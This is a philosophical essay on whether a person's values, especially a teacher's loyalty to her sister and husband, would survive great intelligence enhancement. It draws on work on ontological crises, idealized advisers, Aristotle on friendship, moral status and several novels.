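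Hume's view is also uncomfortable, because if intelligence doesn't produce aims, it can't be relied on to restore them. If enhancement accidentally damaged the teacher's loyalty, making her even cleverer would not bring it back, just as making Bostrom's machine cleverer would not give it an interest in anything besides sand.

She does have a motive to prevent the damage. Bostrom points out that anyone with a final goal has a reason to keep it, since a later self who no longer cares about it won't work for it. He lists exceptions, such as a person who wants to become more compassionate. He also observes that people are often happy to let their values drift, perhaps because they don't know exactly what their values are.

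A person's values would be hard to protect during a large increase in intelligence. The philosopher Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines Clippy, a robot whose programmers have written an instruction to maximise paperclips in a slot in its design. They could make Clippy far cleverer and then check that the slot still held the same words. Humans have no such slot, and our beliefs, desires and habits of thought are tangled together, so a surgeon can't improve some of them and inspect the rest. A reader commenting on *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* also says that keeping preferences fixed while intelligence grows is an unsolved problem for people as well as for AI.

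So the teacher's loyalty could change although neither she nor her doctors wanted it to. There are at least three ways this could happen.

### When the old concepts stop applying

People's goals rely on concepts that may turn out to match nothing in the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) gives the example of a machine whose job is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature. Its model of the world defines temperature as the movement of atoms. Its designers then replace that model with a quantum one, in which atoms are neither basic nor clearly defined. The new model is better, but it gives the machine no obvious way to tell whether it is doing its job. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is a model of what the world contains.

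Losing belief in God is a familiar example of how a change in belief can affect a person's values. Imagine a woman who prays, gives a tenth of her income to the poor and has forgiven her brother because she believes God wants her to. When she stops believing, she no longer has a reason to pray. She may keep giving because she also cares about the poor. Whether she still forgives her brother depends on whether she had another reason to, and she may not know until she thinks about it.

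De Blanc tested a way of carrying a goal from an old model to a new one. A machine believes that it stands in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to be on the square at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. De Blanc's program looks for the best way to match new squares with old ones, so that each model predicts as well as possible what the other predicts about the machine's movements and what it will see. The match can be a matter of probability. The program then works out the value of each new square:

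- Take the chance that the new square matches a given old square.
- Multiply it by the value of that old square.
- Add up the results for all the old squares.

In the best of ten runs, the new right-hand end matched the old right-hand end, so the goal survived intact. The new middle square matched each of the two old middle squares with a probability of about a half. If the goal had instead been to stand on the second square from the left, the new middle square would have been worth about half as much as the second square, even though the original goal gave no square partial value. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says that it would take too much computation for large models. But the example suggests why some values survive better than others. The machine can detect the end of the corridor, but it can't tell the squares in between apart.

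The teacher's sister is more like the end of the corridor. The teacher knows her by her face, her voice and their forty years of shared history, and needs no theory to identify her. If a DNA test showed that the hospital had given their parents the wrong baby, the teacher would have to stop believing that they are biological sisters, but she would probably still ring her sister on Sunday.

A deeper change might strain her loyalty more. At the far level she might stop thinking of people as lasting individuals, and find that "my sister" corresponds to nothing in particular. Parfit went through something like a mild version of this when he came to believe that personal identity is not a deep fact. He wrote that he then cared less about his own death and felt closer to other people. His values changed after his concepts did, though probably not in a way that a sister would object to.

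New concepts don't necessarily destroy old values. Every year thousands of physics students learn that the world is not made of small solid objects with definite positions, and they go on liking the same music and being attracted to the same people. Few intellectual changes are as large as the move from classical to quantum physics, yet it doesn't seem to affect their private lives.

This is because a new physical theory has to account for the everyday world that the old one described. Chairs, songs and sisters still exist as large-scale patterns, so anyone who cared about them can go on caring about them. When a woman loses her faith, nothing in her new picture of the world takes the place of God. The example of the students therefore applies only to values whose objects reappear in the new picture, as the sister probably does.

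The students are also a limited test because they use quantum mechanics for only a few hours a week and spend the rest of their time with people who talk about ordinary objects like tables. The far-level woman might think in her new concepts all day, even when looking at her sister. And a physics course doesn't make anyone enormously more intelligent, so the example can't rule out that greater intelligence changes values in some other way.

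### When something better comes along

Suppose that, on the teacher's own scale, an evening with her sister is worth 10 and the best other use of the evening is worth 6. She visits her sister. At the far level, the best alternative might be worth 1,000, because she can now spend the evening on a kind of music or mathematics that no human has ever been able to follow. She stays at home. Her attachment has not weakened, since the evening with her sister is still worth 10, but her sister sees less of her than if the teacher had stopped caring and had nothing better to do.

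Enjoyment works like this, but loyalty mostly doesn't. When her sister is in hospital, the teacher doesn't check whether there is a better way to spend the afternoon. The philosopher Joseph Raz pointed out that we have some reasons not to weigh certain other reasons, and a promise is the standard example. If the teacher's loyalty is like a promise, she won't weigh the rival attraction at all, whether it is worth 6 or 1,000. We should therefore expect new pleasures to displace her card games more than her hospital visits.

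Her new options might also be more important, as well as more enjoyable. Even a loyal sister would miss a Sunday call to pull a child out of a river. A far-level woman who could spend that hour working out a treatment for a disease would have a similarly strong reason to miss the call every week. Doctors in wartime have neglected their families for similar reasons while loving them as much as ever. So she could repeatedly put such work ahead of her family without becoming less loyal to them.

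More worryingly, new experiences might change what she values. Carlsmith asks us to imagine machines that induce bliss. People who spend time in them come to regard that time as the highest good, because their brains receive such strong reward signals. These signals are similar in kind to those from travel, good food or falling in love. You care more about other things now, but you learn that the machine would change your mind too. Carlsmith doesn't know whether to call the result an addiction or a discovery of how good these experiences are.

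If the far-level woman found ordinary company flat after such experiences, she might wrongly conclude that her sister had never been worth so many Sundays. Her sister would be as funny and as difficult as before, and the only new fact would be that something else produces a stronger signal. Someone who finds an apple tasteless after eating a bag of sweets usually realises that the sweets are the reason.

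### When one part of the brain changes and the rest doesn't

The other two kinds of change happen through the teacher's thoughts or experiences, but her loyalty could also change because somebody altered her brain, as patients with electrodes have sometimes found. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI who favours human enhancement, argued in 2009 that the brain was not built to be upgraded. Each part evolved among other parts that worked in a particular way, so if a surgeon enlarges one, the others receive signals outside the range they evolved to handle. A second change then starts from a brain already under strain, and a fifth or sixth may use up its remaining tolerance.

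His main example is Williams syndrome, a rare condition in which a short stretch of chromosome 7 is missing. People who have it are usually very sociable, and as children they often lack the normal wariness of strangers. They tend to talk well but struggle with arithmetic and simple puzzles about shapes. In his book *The Symbolic Species*, the anthropologist Terrence Deacon suggests that the back of their cortex is unusually small while the frontal areas are spared. The frontal areas, which deal with social matters among other things, would then have more influence than usual without having grown. If that is right, changing the proportions of the brain is enough to change how someone feels about other people.

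The explanation is disputed. People with Williams syndrome may talk well partly because they practise so much, and linguists who have studied their speech closely find more grammatical errors than a casual listener would notice. Critics also dispute the wider argument. Brains often adapt to serious injury, which suggests that they can tolerate a good deal of disruption. Some improvements may also have failed to evolve only because they required too much food or a head too large for birth, and neither constraint need stop a surgeon today.

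These are good reasons to think that some upgrades would work, but they provide little reassurance that a person's values would survive. A person's brain can adapt to a change and function perfectly well even though their feelings are different. The teacher's doctors could find her memory, reasoning and balance excellent and still have no test for whether she takes her sister's side as she did before.

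Her loyalty has several parts, and she could lose any of them. One part is worry. She rings her sister on Sundays partly because she becomes uneasy when she hasn't heard from her, so a treatment that made her calmer might also make her ring less. Too much warmth could damage her loyalty as much as too little. If the enlarged part of her brain made her delighted by everyone she met, as some children with Williams syndrome are, she would be kinder than before, but her sister would no longer be special to her, and loyalty requires favouring some people over others.

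Yudkowsky also warned that people who altered their own brains might not notice if their goals shifted a little at a time. The teacher would have to use her altered brain to check whether her goals had changed. Her sister might notice first, but a long series of small shifts, each acceptable to the person she had become by then, is harder to guard against than a single large one.

### Growth or loss

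Some changes of value are improvements, and a person whose values never improved would be rather stunted. Carlsmith gives some examples. Alfred wants his puppy Doggo to be happy, but Doggo is a simple robot that feels nothing. If Alfred knew, he would stop caring about Doggo in that way, and nobody would say his character had suffered. Betty is passionate about a cause but would give it up if she realised that she mainly wanted to impress a friend. Similarly, if the teacher learned that her sister had been stealing from their mother for years and became less loyal, she would be responding to the facts.

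Other examples are much less clear. Carlsmith imagines a novel with no false statements or logical errors that regularly turns its readers into egoists. You are an altruist, and you learn that it would convert you too. You could call the book brainwashing or say that it reveals a better way of life. If you read it, you will take the second view, so your opinion afterwards can hardly settle which description is right.

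The contented victims in *Invasion of the Body Snatchers* raise the same problem, and Carlsmith concludes that this kind of self-approval is too easy to get. If the far-level woman tells her husband she is glad to be free of her sister, he learns that the change is stable but not whether it is good.

Asking the earlier self instead doesn't help much. A bigot might sincerely refuse any treatment that would cure his bigotry, and most ten-year-olds would refuse to become people who enjoy kissing. Requiring people's advance approval for any change in their values would prevent a good deal of growth along with the damage.

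Carlsmith also discusses a test that came out of a conversation with the researcher Carl Shulman. If a method of persuasion would have worked whatever its message, that counts against it. A pattern of pixels that could make you believe anything doesn't give you reasons for the belief. But the teacher would have become loyal to whichever sister her parents had brought home, so by this test her loyalty was suspect from the start. Carlsmith accepts that attachments to families and home towns form this way. The test suits opinions better than attachments, since nobody thinks a woman should love her sister because she compared her with other people's sisters and found her better.

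A better test is to ask what explains the change. If the teacher changed because she learned something about her sister, herself or their life together, and her earlier self would have thought it mattered, the change is probably growth, even if it is painful. If the whole explanation lies in the wiring of her brain or the strength of a reward, it is probably loss, however contented she is. Learning about the theft therefore passes the test, while the bliss machine and the misplaced electrode fail.

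The test is least useful at the far level. The woman there may say that she has learned something about her sister, or about loyalty, that the teacher could never have understood, so the teacher can't judge whether it would have mattered to her. Her family couldn't judge either, just as ordinary ants couldn't judge a clever nestmate's reasons for giving up foraging to work on a cure.

### Asking the person you would be if you knew everything

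Some ethicists would let the cleverer woman decide. According to Peter Railton, who developed the idea in the 1980s, a person's good is roughly what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and reasoned without error. In his example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and longs for a glass of milk to remind him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to drink clear fluids instead, so on Railton's view clear fluids are good for him.

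Carlsmith uses the term "idealizing subjectivism" for the view that something is valuable for a person *because* she would value it after a suitable process of improvement. Yudkowsky takes the same general approach in "coherent extrapolated volition", his proposal that a powerful AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were, in the phrase Carlsmith quotes, "more the person you wished you were".

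If some theory of this kind is true, enhancement looks much less threatening, because it would turn the teacher into something like her own ideal adviser. If the far-level woman lost interest in her sister, that would be evidence that the teacher's loyalty had been based on a mistake. This argument depends on whether the adviser deserves such authority.

Carlsmith thinks people underestimate how strange such an adviser would be. Nobody with a human brain could be fully informed, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world consists of complicated patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirror-like machines, computing something ordinary Joe has no concept of. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, though probably not conscious. Ordinary Joe would prefer a world of puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that choosing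 the puppies would be a terrible mistake.

Carlsmith then asks what an ant or a dog would value if it had full information. Perhaps we could start with a dog called Fido and build a mind that knew everything. But the fact that this mind used to be Fido would be an odd reason to let it decide whether the vet should put Fido down. Carlsmith asks what makes human beings different, if anything does. One possible answer is that a person sometimes wants to know what she would think if she understood more, and no dog ever has. When the teacher wonders whether she is too soft on her sister, she already wants a better-informed opinion than her own. That gives some authority to a wiser version of herself, though perhaps not to a version the size of a galaxy.

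Railton's version copes with the strangeness better than it may seem to, because it holds that the teacher should want what her adviser would want *for her*, as she is now, rather than what the adviser wants for herself. A galaxy-sized adviser might love patterns of light and still advise the teacher to ring her sister. But this assumes that the adviser still cares about the teacher, which a large increase in intelligence puts in doubt.

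The philosopher Connie Rosati made the best-known objection to these theories in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). She begins with choices between a religious and a secular life, or between a life in the arts and one in business. Each life would make us a different sort of person and lead us to love some of what it contained. An adviser who knew both lives fully would need to know what each is like for the person who lives it. It is hard to see how one woman could feel both a believer's certainty and an atheist's relief and still be enough like the teacher to speak for her.

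Rosati's complaint is partly about authority. According to Norlin's (1995) review, she holds that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. An adviser who had been through every possible life might be wise but might also be a stranger, and the teacher could fairly ask why a stranger's wishes should count as her own good. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, discusses Rosati's further objection that full-information theories identify a person with her present motives, although her ideals may conflict with them. Beaulieu replies that we can count those ideals among her motives. This seems fair, since the teacher's wish to be a good sister is as much a part of her as her irritation with her sister, but it doesn't make the adviser less of a stranger.

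A person may also have several ideal advisers who disagree. People's values often depend on the order in which things happen to them, and Carlsmith suspects that this would still be true of his ideal selves. Suppose the teacher had her memory enhanced first. She might spend a month recalling every kindness her sister had done her, and become more devoted to her than ever. If her abstract reasoning were enhanced first, she might side with Godwin, decide that favouritism is indefensible, and later recall the same kindnesses without being much moved. Both versions of her would end up with every ability on the list and approve of the route they had taken, but they would disagree about the sister.

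Carlsmith considers the possibility that nearly all ways of improving a person would lead to the same values in the end, but he doesn't rely on it. He also considers letting the person choose the process of improvement herself, but she may be as confused about that as about everything else. We could ask which process her improved self would choose, but we would first have to say how to improve her. He could simply stipulate a process, such as ten copies of himself thinking for a thousand years while another ten check every step, but he would then wonder why it shouldn't be a hundred copies and a billion years.

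Ideal selves can still be useful. Carlsmith thinks it unlikely that many of his ideal selves would want to eat as many bricks as possible, and where most of them agree, it may be sensible to listen. But where they disagree, there is no further fact about what he would want for him to discover. Carlsmith concludes that we can't spend our lives trying to approximate an ideal self, and have to create ourselves, often in the present. So the teacher's far-level self won't simply reveal how much her sister really mattered to her. The answer will depend partly on what she decides to preserve and the order in which she does things.

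### Choosing to become someone else

She still has to decide whether to go ahead. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that our usual way of making decisions fails for choices like this one. Normally we imagine how each option would turn out and pick the one we like best. But some experiences teach us something we couldn't learn any other way, and some also change what we care about. Paul's example is becoming a vampire. Your friends have all done it and say it is marvellous, but that no human being can understand what it is like. You can't judge by imagining it, and your friends may be enthusiastic only because becoming vampires changed them.

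Her main real-life example is having a first child. Bostrom uses the same case to show that people sometimes change their final goals on purpose. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love it for its own sake. He suggests that such a person may already want to be someone who cares about another person in that way, or may want a role in life that requires it, so the new value fulfils an older one.

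Enhancement could be like this for the teacher if she had always wanted to understand more than she does. But a future parent knows roughly which value she will gain, because she expects to love the child, and most parents she asks will say they still love their sisters. The teacher can't name the values she would acquire at the far level, and the first person to reach it can't ask anyone who has already made the change.

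Paul suggests that we make such choices by asking whether we want to find out what the new life is like and who we would become. This is reasonable when the chooser bears most of the risk, but harder to accept when someone else may lose a sister. The teacher might be curious enough to risk changing her own values. Her sister has no particular reason to be curious, and she will lose the Sunday calls if it goes badly.

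## Friendship, love and family across a gap in intelligence

The teacher's augmentation could hurt the people around her even if it went well. She might reach the far level happy and kind, and her husband, her sister and her Thursday friends might still lose her company. Aristotle considered a similar case in the *Nicomachean Ethics* in the fourth century BC, asking whether we really want our friends to become gods.

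He allowed that unequal people can be friends. A father and son can, or a ruler and his subjects, as long as the better party receives more affection than he gives. Such friendships survive a good deal of inequality, and Aristotle thought nobody could say exactly how much. But he was sure that it becomes too much when one party is as remote as a god. This creates a puzzle:

1. A true friend wants what is good for you, for your own sake.
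2. The greatest good you could have is to become a god.
3. If you became a god, the two of you could no longer be friends.

So a true friend would wish for the end of the friendship, and would lose one of the best things in his own life if he got his wish. Aristotle answers that the friend "would have to remain himself, whatever that may be", in the translation quoted in National Catholic Register's *Aristotle’s Doubt and the Glory of Christian Friendship*. We therefore wish him only the greatest goods he can have while remaining human. Aristotle adds that we may not wish him even all of those, since everyone wishes good things for himself most of all.

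This answer assumes that nobody can become a god and remain himself. But a person might stop being human and still be the same individual, with the same character. If the teacher's husband believed this of her, he couldn't use Aristotle's main reply to justify wanting her to stay as she was. He could appeal only to the remark about wishing good things for himself. That motive is understandable but not very noble, and people often overcome it. In nineteenth-century Ireland, families held "American wakes" for emigrating sons and daughters they expected never to see again, though many of the parents had wanted them to go.

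*Friendship and the Divine Wish* (2017) argues that Aristotle's account of perfect friendship gives us grounds to keep the wish, as a limit that helps to define such friendship. The Irish parents make this easy to believe, but they also show that wishing someone the greatest good doesn't make the loss any smaller. The National Catholic Register's writer reads the passage as a pagan's unknowing longing for the Incarnation, in which the greater party, God, closes the gap by becoming human. A far-level woman might do something similar for an evening if she could still think at her old speed and with her old concepts.

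### What the gap would destroy

Aristotle thought that friends above all live together, which for human beings means "sharing in discussion and thought" rather than feeding in the same place, as cattle do. He says friends spend their days together on whatever they love most, whether that is drinking, dice, hunting or philosophy. The teacher and her friends play cards. At the far level she might love a kind of mathematics that none of them could follow. She could still come on Thursdays, but she would be playing as an adult plays snakes and ladders with a four-year-old. Adults often enjoy that, though more for the child's company than for the game.

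She would probably understand her husband better than ever, while much of her mind would be closed to him. Friendship may not require him to understand much of it. Aristotle says that friendship requires goodwill on both sides, and that each friend must recognise the other's. Her husband would therefore have to know that she meant him well, but he wouldn't have to follow her thoughts, just as a topologist's husband doesn't have to understand topology. However, he might lose the signs by which he now recognises her goodwill.

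The friendship could survive even if she no longer needed him. The few commentators on the puzzle have mostly thought otherwise, according to *Friendship and the Divine Wish*, because a human being can't repay a god. But Aristotle himself argues elsewhere that even supremely happy people need friends. They need someone to do good to, and they take pleasure in watching a good friend act well and in being aware of the friend's existence much as they are aware of their own. A far-level woman could have all of this with an ordinary husband who never did anything useful for her.

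So the gap harms their shared activities most. It also does a good deal of harm to his understanding of her, but surprisingly little to her reasons for wanting a friend. Greater intelligence might also remove a limit we rarely notice on how many close friends a person can have. Aristotle thought nobody could be close to many people, because we can't divide our days among them and because one friend may be celebrating while another is in mourning. A mind that can attend to many things at once might overcome both obstacles. The teacher could then give ten thousand people the attention she now gives her husband, and he would no longer be one of the few people close to her.

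### Why he loves her

The couple's prospects also depend on what love is. A natural view is that her husband loves her for her qualities, such as her jokes and her patience with slow pupils. If so, augmentation might make him love her more, provided he could still appreciate those qualities once they had improved. Her love for him would be in more danger, because he is only as funny as he was before and she can now meet people who are far funnier.

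Critics object that this view would have us exchange our partners whenever someone better came along, and we don't usually think that a person who does this was in love. A defender can answer that the most lovable qualities have little to do with intelligence. The relatives of dementia patients, for instance, cared most about moral changes. A kind man doesn't become less kind when his wife learns more physics. He might look less kind, though, if augmentation improved her character too. According to *Moral enhancement and those left behind*, widespread moral enhancement would raise the standards for praise and blame, making it much harder for the unenhanced to do anything praiseworthy, and a single enhanced spouse might have the same effect within a marriage.

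Under this theory, a couple who were both augmented would have no guarantee that they would still love each other. Each would have to find the augmented partner lovable on his or her merits, and their having been well matched before would be only moderate evidence that they still were.

Niko Kolodny's "Love as Valuing a Relationship" (2003) gives the husband a better defence. Kolodny thinks our reason for loving a particular person is the relationship we have with them, including its history. Nobody the teacher meets at the far level, however brilliant, has spent years married to her. So no rival can match her reason to love her husband, and that reason doesn't weaken as she grows cleverer.

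But Kolodny distinguishes family ties, which exist whatever the people in them feel, from friendships and romances, which last only while both people go on caring about each other. The teacher's sister will still be her sister if their Sunday calls stop. A marriage in which the partners share nothing has ended as a loving relationship, even if they are still legally married. On this theory, the teacher's reason to love her sister is more secure than her reason to love her husband. If both partners were augmented, they would keep their history and could go on adding to it. But the theory concerns what reason the teacher would have, not whether she would respond to it. Agar, who thinks human relationships have value only from a human standpoint, would expect her not to.

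The subtitle of Amélie Rorty's well-known 1986 essay on love reverses a line of Shakespeare: "Love is Not Love Which Alters Not When It Alteration Finds". Rorty thought that someone who loves a real person, and not a fixed idea of them, keeps noticing how they change and changes in response. A husband who loved the teacher in this way would not wait for her to become her old self again. He might take up some of her new interests, even if he was bad at them, and change as a result.

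He could do this only as long as he could see what was happening to her. At the mnemonist's level he would manage easily, and at the polymath's level with effort. At the far level he would mostly be guessing, and he would gradually come to love a woman he had made up. If both partners were augmented, each could keep following the other's changes accurately. They could still come to want different lives, and Rorty's theory doesn't rule that out.

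On all three theories, augmenting both partners looks safer for the marriage than augmenting only one, if they change at similar speeds and in compatible ways. That condition is hard to meet, because the order of a person's upgrades might affect her values. And if the teacher's husband is augmented too, there is still a gap between the couple and her sister and the card players, who lose two people instead of one.

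### Bonds that are already unequal

Love between very unequal minds is common, so we don't have to rely on theory alone. But the familiar examples are hard to apply because the husband has to imagine himself as the less intelligent one.

A mother can adore a baby who doesn't know that she has a job, a past or a name, and he is calmer in her arms than in anyone else's. Her love doesn't depend on conversation or on getting anything in return. But she expects the baby to catch up, and much of what she does is meant to help him do so. Evolution has also given human parents a strong tendency to care for babies, and nothing comparable would prepare a far-level woman to care for a middle-aged husband whose intelligence hadn't been increased. And a baby doesn't mind his mother deciding everything, whereas the husband is an adult with responsibilities and opinions of his own.

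A man who nurses his wife through dementia is a closer comparison in one respect, because they were once equals. He may go on loving her for years, partly out of loyalty to a history she can no longer remember. This supports Kolodny's view, since her present qualities could hardly explain his love. But he can no longer make decisions with her, and many people in his position would say they have become more of a nurse than a husband. In the teacher's marriage, the augmented wife would be the carer. Her husband would be in the patient's position, although he would be healthy and would remember when she used to consult him.

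Some relationships between carer and patient were never equal. The philosopher Eva Feder Kittay has often written about her daughter Sesha, who has a severe cognitive disability and can't speak. The two are very affectionate with each other. *Discoursive humanity as a transcendental basis for cognitive disability ethics and policies* explains that Kittay uses a relational view of humanity to argue that people like her daughter have full human worth, and that she disagrees with McMahan, who bases moral worth on an individual's psychological capacities. Whoever is right, Kittay's experience is good evidence that people don't need similar intelligence to love each other or enjoy each other's company. It is less relevant to whether a marriage could continue as a marriage.

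A dog and its owner share an activity better than either of these pairs. They both enjoy the walk, and each is glad to see the other at the end of the day. The dog knows nothing about his owner's work or worries and doesn't seem to suffer for it. But the owner decides what the dog eats, whether he breeds and when a vet should end his life, and may buy another dog a few months later. If the teacher's husband became like a much-loved dog, he would have affection, company and good food, but he would also have good reason to feel insulted.

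These bonds can keep their warmth, loyalty and physical comfort across enormous gaps in intelligence, but none of them gives both sides an equal say, which is a large part of what two adults want from a marriage.

### Three stories

Novelists can follow a couple through a change that no one has yet undergone. Like Brin's novels about dolphins, such stories are weak evidence of what would happen, but they can help us distinguish possible causes that we might otherwise confuse.

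In Daniel Keyes's *Flowers for Algernon*, published as a short story in 1959 and expanded into a novel in 1966, an operation turns Charlie Gordon, a bakery worker with an intellectual disability, into a genius within months. Reactor's *The Rat Race* (2024) discusses a scene at a scientific conference where Charlie learns that Professor Nemur, who runs the project, hasn't read an important new article because nobody has translated it into English. Charlie decides that Nemur and his colleague are frauds. Reactor's critic thinks Charlie treats the scientists with the contempt others once showed him, and calls his journey one of alienation.

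Charlie's intelligence only partly explains his alienation in *Flowers for Algernon*. He discovers that the men at the bakery, whom he thought of as friends, had been laughing at him for years, so the friendship he loses was never real. Some of the rejection also comes from the bakery workers, who push him out because his cleverness frightens them. Charlie does become contemptuous of other people, but intelligence alone doesn't explain this, since many very able people don't feel such contempt.

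His love for Alice Kinnian, who taught him to read, is a better test. He remarks that he is as far from her with an IQ of 185 as he was with one of 70. As the effects of the operation wear off, his intelligence falls closer to hers, and for a short time they are happy together. Then it falls further and he sends her away. His affection for Algernon, the mouse who had the same operation, doesn't depend on how intelligent he is. He looks after the mouse when he is at his most intelligent, and when he can barely spell he asks people to put flowers on its grave. Keyes's story fits the evidence from dogs and babies well, since fondness survives a gap of any size but a partnership works only when the two people are close in intelligence.

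Ted Chiang's "Understand" (1991) describes a meeting between two people whose intelligence has been raised equally far beyond the human range. One of them, Leon Greco, has nearly drowned under ice and receives a hormone that repairs his brain and then keeps increasing his intelligence. Ordinary people soon interest him only as obstacles or tools, and he spends his time looking for ever larger patterns, which he finds beautiful. Then he discovers that another patient, Reynolds, is as intelligent as he is. The two men understand each other more quickly and completely than any human friends could, almost without speaking.

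Reynolds and Greco don't become friends. Reynolds wants to use his abilities to save the world for ordinary people, while Greco cares only about his patterns. Each is in the other's way, so they fight, and Reynolds destroys Greco's mind. Mutual understanding is therefore not enough for friendship, because each man knows exactly what the other wants and doesn't want him to have it. Reynolds also shows that an author can imagine someone that intelligent still caring about unaugmented people. But his concern is for people in general, and Chiang doesn't show him socialising with any of them.

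Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025) describes a couple whose intelligence grows at the same pace. The man, who is lonely at first, starts with augmented-reality glasses and adds an assistant, a program that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, a brain scanner and finally an implant. He meets Elena at a writing event, and they become able to send each other thoughts directly, which frightens them at first. He is ashamed of how lost he was before he met her, and she worries that he will leave if he sees how strongly she fears being abandoned. Later they give up their bodies, and at a second wedding they join their minds so closely that Ngo refers to them as a single being, "ze".

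The romance goes smoothly because neither partner ever gets ahead, and because they connect their minds a little at a time. Ngo also makes it easy for them by never letting them want different things for long. At the end, when the man has to choose alone whether to leave for the stars, he is certain that Elena will make the same choice. The merger may complete their love or end it. Aristotle called a friend "another self", but he also thought good people need someone else to be good to.

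The gap comes back in the next generation. The merged couple have three children, who learn physics by launching rockets through simulated solar systems and play in four dimensions. The children soon spend most of their time in places too strange for their parent to understand. They have tried simulations of human lives, but their parent is sure they still don't understand what it was like to be at war with oneself. So the couple, who avoided the teacher's problem by becoming more intelligent together, end up in her husband's position, unable to keep up with the children they love.

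Near the beginning, the assistant predicts that the man will one day look back and love his present self. He doesn't believe it, but at the end he does, and thinks how "small" and "confused" the young man was. The scene is moving, and it is plausible because many adults feel tender towards their younger selves. But the teacher's husband might not want his wife to love him as someone small and confused, and he would probably notice if she did.

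### Whether she would count for more

He might put up with such tenderness if he could be sure that he still mattered as much as she did. Some philosophers think he might have a lower moral status than she does, meaning that he would count for less morally in his own right. Most people think a person has a higher moral status than a sheep, and the question is whether a far-level woman would have a higher status than a person.

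The philosopher Allen Buchanan doubts that greater intelligence could give someone a higher moral status than other people. He thinks that anyone who can reason about what to do, and can hold others to account and answer to them in turn, has the full status of a person. People differ a lot in how well they do these things, but we don't rank their status by it. On his view, greater ability beyond that threshold makes someone a more able person without raising her status.

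In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status*, Agar (2012) replies that there may be another threshold further up. A language school might put students with quite different amounts of Spanish into the same intermediate class and still have an advanced class. Similarly, the differences among existing people may be too small to affect their status, while a much larger one would. Agar thinks a higher threshold is likely because rocks have no moral status, sheep have some and persons have more, and it would be surprising if the series stopped at exactly our level when reasoning can improve without limit. He expects us to be unable to imagine what the higher status would depend on, since anyone who fully understood the relevant kind of reasoning would already be capable of it. He suggests that we defer to sincere beings who are cleverer than us, as weak students of mathematics defer to strong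 ones.

Three cases are few to extrapolate from. We also know that a sheep counts for more than a rock because things can go well or badly *for* the sheep, and we can give a similar kind of reason for ranking persons above sheep. Agar gives no reason for the fourth step, only an explanation of why he can't. Deferring to the experts is also risky, because they would be judging whether they themselves deserve a higher status.

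In *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement* (2009), McMahan imagines "supra-persons", who exceed us in psychological capacity by more than we exceed the highest animals, and who can live longer and enjoy greater well-being. On the assumption that we may kill one innocent person only if it is the sole way to save about a thousand others from murder, he finds it not implausible that saving 900 supra-persons would be enough to justify the killing. Killing one supra-person might be justified only if it saved 1,100 or even 2,000 ordinary people.

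McMahan suspects Buchanan is right that having more of our present abilities wouldn't raise anyone's moral status. But an enhanced mind might develop new abilities, such as directly experiencing what someone else is feeling while also reflecting on it from its own point of view. That could make it a better moral agent than empathy makes us. McMahan admits that such speculations prove nothing, but he finds the view that we and the supra-persons would all be equals, with every animal below us, "too congenial to be true". His warning about our bias is fair, and it applies equally to a supra-person who believes in her own superiority.

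*Self-serving bias and the structure of moral status* (Douglas, 2012) describes a different account, David DeGrazia's Interests Model, on which all sentient beings have the same status but we owe more to those with more or stronger interests. The husband and wife would have equal status on this model, though a firefighter who could save only one of them might still have to choose her. Jesse Gray connects moral status with vulnerability, and Brennan notes that on Gray's view radical enhancement could lower a person's status.

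If Agar is right, ordinary people would have much to fear even from perfectly moral superiors. We experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for Parkinson's disease, and we would be outraged if a doctor then put a monkey ahead of a human patient on the waiting list. Beings above us might be entitled to treat us the same way. Agar concludes that we should not create them. Once they exist, we could not complain about what they justifiably did to us, only about the decision to create them. By this reasoning, the husband should raise any objection before his wife's first upgrade.

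In *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, Douglas (2012) is sympathetic to the idea that a higher status is possible but rejects Agar's conclusion, because he thinks those harmed could be compensated or the harms outweighed by benefits. Compensation seems more feasible for the husband than for a monkey, because he can ask for terms in advance. But he would have to rely on people he couldn't outwit to keep to those terms.

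Equal status would not guarantee him a say in politics either. Adults run their countries through institutions that children can't vote in and some disabled adults can't understand, and most of us think adults are entitled to do this. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* raises the possibility that greatly enhanced people would be entitled to do the same to the rest of us. The husband might then have no more say in how his town is run than his school-age nephew has now, even if everyone agreed that his life mattered as much as an enhanced person's.

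Status may matter less within the marriage. A father who runs into a burning house to save his baby doesn't first compare the baby's mental capacities with the lodger's. If the far-level woman loved her husband, she would have her own reasons to put him first. But that protection would extend only to the people she loved. Many families nurse a dying dog but eat pork, although pigs are probably about as clever as dogs. The teacher's husband might be safe, while an unaugmented stranger's safety would depend on Buchanan being right.

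## Augmenting a person with machine intelligence

So far the teacher's extra intelligence has mostly come from changes to her own brain. Many people who expect human intelligence to rise a great deal think computers will supply the increase, either through assistants such as today's chatbots or through implants that connect a brain to a machine. Whether such a connection would make *her* more intelligent depends on where the thinking happens.

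Suppose the teacher's sister wants to open another shop and asks her whether to sign a ten-year lease. The teacher could put the rent and likely sales into a spreadsheet and judge the result herself. An implant could improve her memory and attention so that she keeps all forty pages of the lease in mind and spots the clause that would ruin her sister. Or a machine could read the lease, work out the answer and pass it to her, so that the words "don't sign" simply occur to her.

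A teacher might give her sister the same advice whether she uses an improved memory, a spreadsheet or a machine that reasons for her. The improved memory makes her more intelligent, while the spreadsheet only makes her better equipped. If the machine does the reasoning, she seems to have gained a more intelligent companion, whether the machine is in her pocket or her skull. Similarly, an ant does not become cleverer when a reasoner steers it with puffs of scent.

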